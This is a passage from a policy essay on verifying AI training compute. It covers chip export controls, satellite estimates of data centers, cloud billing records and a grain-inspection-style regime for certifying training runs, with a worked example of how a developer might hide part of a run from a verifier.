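Nvidia also had limited control over its chips after the first sale. McGuire describes reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. A chip seller has useful records, but it loses a sale whenever it turns away a suspicious customer. This is much the same conflict of interest that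 a factory's auditor had in Gujarat.

Chinese developers can use advanced American chips without smuggling them, by working remotely on chips that stay where the export documents say they are. Hendrix records that at the hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On 16 November 2026, the US government issued rules that restrict China's rental of large quantities of chips it may not buy and require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

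A rental rule can be enforced only if cloud companies know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without customer identity checks or something similar. Records from these checks would also help a compute regulator add up a developer's work across several providers, but they may miss a customer who rents through a shell company.

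### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Methods could include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately acknowledged that the company could meet them but never put this in writing.

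In early December, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) carried a report that on 3 December Scott supported a group of chip bills for the first time. McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

A location check using signals relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes:

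*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. The real limit is shorter because signals travel more slowly through cables. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may be congested. The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from a computer near the server.

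Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Department of Commerce could choose inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could bring chips back for the visit. The Canadian Grain Commission can guard against the same trick by stopping grain from entering or leaving an elevator during a stock check. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and chips could be moved a long way in that time.

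Location checks could help a regulator build and maintain a list of chips, but they can't show what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip that passes every check in Malaysia may be training an undeclared model for a customer in another country.

### Estimating a data center from above

Outsiders can still look for data centers that owners haven't declared. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Backup generators and electrical substations help distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

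Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and convert the total into power for computing equipment:

*computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

They then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

*number of chips = computing power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × other equipment overhead)*

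At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure, which is unusually close agreement. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

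In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that they could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. It left out a group of similar buildings that had too little cooling for powerful AI chips.

Next, they looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, fans had left coloured "ghosts" because they were moving when the satellite took the picture. Three of the four appeared to be running, and public documents suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

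The pictures couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming chips entered service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910Bs, which together match the performance of about 81,000 H100s. Their 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

The upper end is nearly four times the lower, but the estimate is still good enough for one important question. Converting it to training compute at 40 percent utilization and the H100's 16-bit rate gives:

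| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Possible training in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Central | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| High | 141,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

All three figures exceed 10^26, so a regulator could reasonably ask Horinger's operator how it was using the site. But the estimate is too rough to check the answer. If the operator declared a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the site's remaining capacity could be anywhere from zero to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper end would be enough for a second run of the same size.

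The inference from sales also assumes that a Huawei site contains Huawei chips. A building full of smuggled Nvidia chips could give off the same heat while performing far more computation, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient. The study contains no evidence that this happened at Horinger, but satellite images alone could not rule it out.

### Why small sites are harder to find

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye. A site that large needs land, power lines and a lot of cooling, so its owner would have trouble hiding the construction. A training run just above a legal threshold needs much less of each.

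If each H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, a 5-megawatt site can hold about 3,300 of them. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform 10^25 operations in about 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 50 megawatts over the same period. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant AI compute. So a site could be too small to attract Epoch AI's attention but large enough for a training run that passes either threshold.

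A developer could also divide the 10^26 run between ten 5-megawatt sites, though the run would be somewhat slower. Each building would be harder to identify from above, because its cooling system might belong to an ordinary business. But the whole operation would probably be harder to keep secret, since ten sites need more leases, electricity accounts and staff, and somebody may notice the data traffic between them.

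Large data centers can also be hard to assess from the outside. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. In another case, its analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin had 1.5 gigawatts of power. They corrected the error because the figure was implausible for a building of that size, but a 50 percent error would have been harder to spot.

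In the United States, permits and local reports fill some of the gaps, because owners usually need approval for diesel generators. Many other countries publish less. Even outsiders with a good estimate of the hardware often can't tell who rents it or how the tenants divide it. Records from customers and power companies could answer some of these questions, but only for someone with the authority to demand them.

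### What the known cases leave out

When Epoch AI launched its database, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By September 2026, *AI data centers* estimated that the database covered 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

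Much of the other half probably sits in ordinary commercial data centers that Epoch AI has not yet examined. But any concealed site would also be in that half, and chip sales data can't distinguish concealed sites from unexamined ones. Even an account that covered all but 1 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would leave 150,000 unexplained, nearly twice Horinger's total.

Smuggling prosecutions are also a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs. Ten known networks would imply 20 in total if investigators catch half of them, or 200 if they catch one in 20. A rise in prosecutions could reflect more smuggling or better policing. Careless smugglers also tend to be the ones caught, so the known cases may make evasion look easier to detect than it is.

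A second, independent search for data centers can help estimate how many the first one missed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that several organizations want to use satellite images to track data centers. Suppose one group finds 80 sites in a region, another finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The second group found 60 percent of the first group's sites. If it also found 60 percent of all the sites in the region, there are 100. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

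That calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. If both groups look for rooftop fans and new substations, both will miss sites whose owners disguise those features, and the estimate will still be 100 however many such sites there are.

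## A compute inspection system built from the grain rules

A regulator adapting Canada's grain rules to training compute would start with a list of data centers, because the Canada Grain Act applies most of its duties to licensed elevators. It would then need counterparts to the scale, the seller's declaration and the kilogram of wheat used to settle a dispute. In the table, a match is close if the compute counterpart would serve much the same purpose as the grain rule, partial if it would serve some of that purpose, and failed if it would serve almost none.

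| Grain rule | Compute counterpart | Match | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed elevator | Registered data center | Close | An inspector can compare a fixed site with its description |
| Seller's declaration | Run report | Close | Both put a claim on record before anyone disputes it |
| Yearly standard samples | Yearly counting standard | Close | Both fix a definition that changes over time |
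| Approved scale | Approved meter | Partial | A meter can count chip-hours and electricity, but not FLOP |
| Retained sample | Sealed logs and checkpoints | Partial | They can show that a declared run happened, but not that it was the only one |
| Top grade if the operator fails to inspect | Presumption that unexplained capacity trained a model | Partial | There may be no second party to claim the benefit |
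| Lighter checks between licensed elevators | Lighter checks between registered sites | Partial | The receiving site may not recognize what has arrived |
| Stock check with a freeze | Capacity audit with a freeze | Failed | The chips remain, but their past operations do not |
| Official weighing before export | Official check before a model leaves | Failed | A file's size doesn't reveal the compute behind it |

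### Where the rules carry over

Registration is the easiest rule to copy. The owner would describe the site's chips, network and power supply, and report any changes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that the United States already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of data center that has advance approval to receive controlled chips. They also suggest asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice. If 5 percent of the chips on a site's list had gone elsewhere, a request for 60 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. An inspection visit is easier to fake than a chip return. In the smuggling case with the dummy servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

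Before training began, the developer would list the model, the sites, the starting parameters and the expected number of chip-hours in the run report. The developer would correct the report at the end. As with grain declarations, the law should punish only knowingly false statements, since an honest team can easily miscount.

A yearly counting standard would define which operations count, and each training run would be counted under the edition in force when it started. A small reference run with a published FLOP total would serve the same purpose as the grain inspectors' standard sample, and every developer's counting software would have to reproduce that total. This test would catch software that counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones.

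The stock check fails because a data center has no stock of past computation. Freezing the site would also be expensive. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million, and the inspector would learn nothing about the month before. A better rule would forbid the owner to delete any logs or checkpoints but let the chips keep working. Baker and colleagues would reserve a shutdown for emergencies. For ordinary doubts, they suggest asking for clarification first, then, if necessary, moving to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive checks.

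### Presuming the worst

A terminal operator that fails to inspect arriving wheat may have to treat it as the top grade. For compute, the regulator could presume that any capacity a site can't explain went into training a single model. If a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, had no records for 90 days, the regulator would presume a training run of 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilization. Keeping records would be much less burdensome for the operator than accepting that figure.

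It is hard to decide what should follow from the presumption. Top-grade wheat has a price, so the grain operator pays the sender, who is there to claim the money. But a presumed training run produces no model that anyone can test, and a developer that already meets the legal duties for its largest model might lose nothing. The site should therefore face closer monitoring in the next quarter and eventually lose its registration.

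The regulator also has to set a limit on unexplained capacity. Suppose the share of capacity that honest sites fail to explain is normally distributed, with a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A limit of 5 percent would then flag about one in six honest sites each quarter. A site should be able to rebut the presumption, and the regulator should question a site about a single bad quarter before penalizing it.

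Refusing access is different from keeping bad records. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and a compute regulator could reasonably do the same.

### The cloud bill as a point of sale

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they identify customers and report suspicious payments. A cloud company could check notices of large training runs, as in the scheme the UN brief describes, and could also keep records and cut off customers who broke the rules.

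When a developer rents chips, both parties have a reason to measure the compute used. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours, at $2 per chip-hour. The bill is $172.8 million, and a meter that reads 1 percent high costs the developer about $1.7 million. The developer will want to check the meter, as a farmer might watch the grain elevator's scale.

But the two sides would agree only on chip-hours. At the same peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, those 86.4 million hours amount to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 1.6 × 10^26 at 50 percent, so a bill that neither side disputes could be for a run above or below a 10^26 threshold.

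Cloud companies have other records that can narrow the range. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' review of company policies and their interviews with six providers.

| Record | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who claims to be renting | Much of it |
| Chips assigned and hours billed | An upper limit on compute | Hardly, if at all |
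| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether chips work together, and roughly how hard | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of operations | Partly, at a similar cost; only some providers collect it |
| Code and training data | What the customer was computing | Providers normally can't inspect these |

A billing record can overstate how much compute a customer used, because the customer may reserve chips for months and leave them idle. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates and measures usage. Software that sorts workloads by their activity has reached 95 percent accuracy on a research dataset, but Heim and colleagues think a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

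The bigger weakness is that neither the cloud company nor its customer loses money if they describe training as inference. The cloud company may lose the customer by reporting the truth. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in AI developers that rent their data centers, which gives them another reason not to check closely. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). If reporting is voluntary, companies that report may lose business to competitors that don't.

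Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits instead. Twice a year, a provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP, compare the hours with its billing records and send the results to the government or an accredited auditor. Because the provider would do these calculations itself, the auditor should also ask some customers how many hours they bought. A provider that wanted to hide one customer's run under another's name would then need both customers to lie.

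### When the developer owns the data center

A developer that trains in its own data center sends no bill to anyone outside the company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to large companies that use their computers internally, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by saying it isn't a customer. That closes a legal gap, but the transaction still has no second party. The company could make its data center division invoice its research division, but an error in the invoice would move no money between owners. The same is true when one grain company owns both the primary and the terminal elevator.

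The electricity supplier is a possible substitute. If 40,000 chips each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including their share of other equipment, they use about 130 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. At $60 a megawatt-hour, the bill is about $7.8 million, so the supplier has a reason to object if the meter reads low, and the developer if it reads high. The bill sets a rough limit on how much computation the chips could have done. It is less useful if the site is shared, and there may be no bill if the developer generates its own power.

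It would be better to require official metering at these sites, much as Canada requires official weighing for most grain exports. Rented clusters could use the provider's approved meter, subject to random checks, but a developer's own cluster would need a meter that the verifier had sealed and could read.

This would put the heaviest burden on the companies with the largest data centers. They might respond by moving the buildings into a separate company they control, so the lighter rule should depend on who ultimately owns both sides.

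### Who chooses the verifier, and who pays

For exports, where the buyer is absent, the Canadian Grain Commission doesn't let private inspectors act on its behalf. Compute is closer to that case than to grain arriving at a terminal. The Gujarat experiment is another reason not to let the developer choose its verifier. A public body should assign each verifier at random, pay it a fixed fee and repeat some of its work.

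The public body could still hire private firms. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the US export control agency has too little money and staff to do all the checking itself, and suggest using accredited auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows several safeguards from established kinds of auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits.

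A strict waiting period could leave very few qualified people, and many experts own shares in the leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. That seems reasonable for repairing a meter, but less so for deciding whether a former employer's unexplained hours had an innocent cause.

The money should come from a yearly levy on registered chips. A fee for each inspected run would raise the verifier's income when developers trained more models, and would give developers a reason to report fewer runs. A levy of $10 on each of 5 million chips would raise $50 million. The Canadian Grain Commission collected a similar amount in 2023–24, about C$51 million, but its costs were C$76 million. It had handled less grain than expected and had to draw on a fund that it can carry over from year to year. The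 number of registered chips should be steadier than a harvest, though a verifier would still need a reserve for a year with several expensive disputes.

### Appeals and secrets

A developer will appeal if the verifier's count is too high but not if it is too low, so undercounts would go uncorrected if only developers could appeal. The cloud company should also be able to contest the chip-hours, and any regulator that relies on the certificate should be able to contest the total. Canadian grain law is a poor model here, because an overseas buyer normally can't appeal the grade of a cargo.

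Speed matters less than it does for wheat because no ship is waiting at the berth. The parties could therefore have 60 days instead of 15, as long as the developer kept the evidence until the case ended. A technical panel that had no part in the original check should decide the count. Courts should be able to review the penalties, which could be very large.

The rule that a grain sample becomes the Commission's property would be unacceptable for a model. The developer should keep the files and at first give the verifier only their hashes, as in Shavit's design. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a model processes in use would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is the harder problem, because those records could include medical questions or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the records for only a few days, or saving a small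 random sample.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the underlying problem a tradeoff between transparency and security. A country that proves what its computers did may also reveal something that makes it less safe. Their solution for the most sensitive work includes a data center that both sides have inspected, which would serve the same purpose as Shavit's trusted cluster. Nuclear inspection is a simpler precedent for reading meters. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors check the logs on site while the owner supervises, and the owner could open a random selection of the devices to make sure they contain nothing else.

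The verifier also poses a risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some tools for checking computation could let a government monitor and control chips much more widely. A meter that can only record is safer in this respect than one that can also switch a chip off.

### Transfers between registered sites

Developers could face lighter checks when they move a half-trained model between registered data centers, as grain companies do when they move grain between licensed elevators. The first site would record the model's hash and its running total of FLOP, and the second would start from that total. Nobody would need to repeat any training at the handover.

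If three sites each performed 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the last would report a total of 1.2 × 10^26, so splitting the run would not avoid the threshold. This works only if the second site knows that it has received a model. Cloud companies normally can't look inside customers' files, and a checkpoint can look like any other large file. A cloud company that doesn't recognize a model can't refuse it the way a grain elevator can refuse a delivery that the sender failed to weigh.

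A developer could then use 40,000 chips for 30 days at each of three companies, and each company would see only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues suggest watching the rate of computing as well as the total. Anyone renting 40,000 chips could pass 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, so each company would report the developer even if the developer left after a month. A developer could avoid that rule by using about 13,000 chips at all three companies at once. To catch this, the companies would have to pool their records, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, just as banks share signs of fraud.

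Exempting small sites would also be risky, since a developer could divide a run among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a physical limit on the connections between chips as one remedy. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and an outside connection that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for efficient training across groups.

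A regulator could create a lighter class of registration for such sites, much as Canada has different licences for different kinds of grain elevators. These sites could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to declare any outputs it used for training.

### Two rival models

Nuclear safeguards are the most common comparison for international checks on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't secretly diverting material to weapons. Its great advantage over the grain system is that it looks for anything a country has left out of its declaration, whereas a grain inspector mostly deals with cargoes that someone has presented. Baker and colleagues started their own framework from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations.

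*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for copying the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras, satellite images, material accounts and environmental samples. It credits the agency with uncovering undeclared nuclear activities in Iran and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. The Iranian case also depended on an exiled opposition group, which publicly identified the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors visited it. In North Korea, samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

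Computation leaves no comparable residue. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited work, and concludes that they would need to monitor the work as it happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pairs power monitoring with environmental sampling, but a power meter must be running during the computation, while a swab can pick up particles long afterwards. Chips also emit no radiation that a border detector could find.

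The nuclear model is still useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that verifying AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers prepared methods in advance and focused on hardware. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but that there is no such shortcut for judging an AI system's abilities. Counting chips and hours is closer to counting centrifuges, which is a good reason to verify compute even though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

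Compute inspection also resembles financial audit. Auditors can't observe last year's sales, so they compare a company's books with invoices and ask banks and customers to confirm the figures. A compute auditor would similarly check run reports against cloud bills and electricity records. Financial auditors also have long experience of deciding when an unexplained difference is large enough to matter.

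The main weakness of auditors is that the company they audit usually pays them, as in Gujarat. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned large consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by limiting the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients and creating a new board to oversee them.

Financial audit is probably a better model than grain inspection for checking a training run that has already finished, and nuclear safeguards are better for finding unregistered sites. The grain rules are most useful at the handover between two businesses. They specify who measures, who may object, which sample decides the matter and what happens if someone skips the check. Neither financial audit nor nuclear safeguards offers as ready a way to deal with a skipped check in an ordinary commercial dispute.

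### One run, from registration to certificate

Suppose the developer renting 40,000 chips plans to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26.

The cloud company has already registered the site, and a verifier has checked a random selection of its chips. The developer files its run report and commits to its code and settings. The verifier then publishes a random number, which the developer must use to generate the model's starting parameters. This prevents the developer from starting with a model it has already trained elsewhere.

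Training takes 2,083 hours. Every hour, the developer sends the verifier a hash of the latest checkpoint and of the data used since the previous checkpoint. The cloud company's meter records the chip-hours, and the developer checks them against its bill. From time to time, the verifier picks past hours at random, and the developer can then delete the checkpoints it no longer needs, as in SciCheck.

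The verifier draws 50 hours of training in all and repeats them in an isolated facility. This takes 2 million chip-hours, or about three weeks on 4,000 similar chips, and at $2 an hour costs $4 million, a little over 2 percent of the rental bill. A levy that raised $50 million could pay for only about a dozen such checks, with nothing left for staff. The levy would have to rise if many developers trained at this scale.

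The developer can't predict which 50 hours the verifier will draw. To hide a second run of 10^25 FLOP at the same utilization, it would have to invent about 174 of its 2,083 declared hours of work. If re-running an invented hour always exposes it, a draw of 50 would miss all the invented hours about 1.3 percent of the time.

The verifier then reconciles the declared training with the billed chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, the training accounts for 83.3 million of the 86.4 million chip-hours. The developer says the other 3.1 million went on restarts and tests. At the same utilization, those hours could have supported at most about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier still can't be sure that the declared work needed all its hours. If the software could have run at 50 percent utilization, the developer would have had another 16.7 million chip-hours to spare. Timing the repeated segments would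 help, although 4,000 chips may not behave exactly like 40,000.

The certificate lists a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the edition of the counting standard, the unexplained hours and the hash of the finished model. Unlike a grain certificate, it describes the work done at the site and doesn't travel with a shipment. Anyone with access to the released model can compare its hash with the one on the certificate.

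### Moving part of the run elsewhere

Now suppose the developer does 30 percent of the work (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) at an unregistered site and reports only the other 8.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. About 11,600 chips could do the hidden part in 90 days, using roughly 17 megawatts. The developer rents fewer chips from the cloud company, so the registered site's account still balances. The system can catch the developer only if the hidden work leaves evidence in the model's records.

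If the hidden training came before the registered run, the run would have to start from parameters that didn't match the verifier's random number. If it came during a pause in the run, the checkpoint at the restart would differ from the one at the pause. If it came after the run, anyone who compared the released model with the certificate would find that they didn't match. The developer might attribute the mismatch to a little harmless fine-tuning, but it would then have to account for the compute used.

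If both sites trained the model at the same time, updates from the unregistered site would keep arriving during the registered run. The verifier could not reproduce the hourly checkpoints without those updates, so the developer would have to explain where they came from.

The developer could avoid all of these checks by using the unregistered site to produce training data. A model there could use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to generate text or solved problems, and the developer could describe the files as purchased or written by people. The registered run would start from the right parameters, every hour the verifier repeated would match, and the certificate would be correct for the registered site. If the counting standard included compute used to generate synthetic data, the total for the model would be wrong by 30 percent.

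The verifier could require a record of origin for every large dataset and ask the supposed seller to confirm the sale. That would expose a careless lie, but not one the seller had agreed to support. Wheat from an unlicensed bin still has to cross the terminal's scale, which gives its full weight. But a verifier who measures the size of a text file still can't tell how much compute went into writing it.
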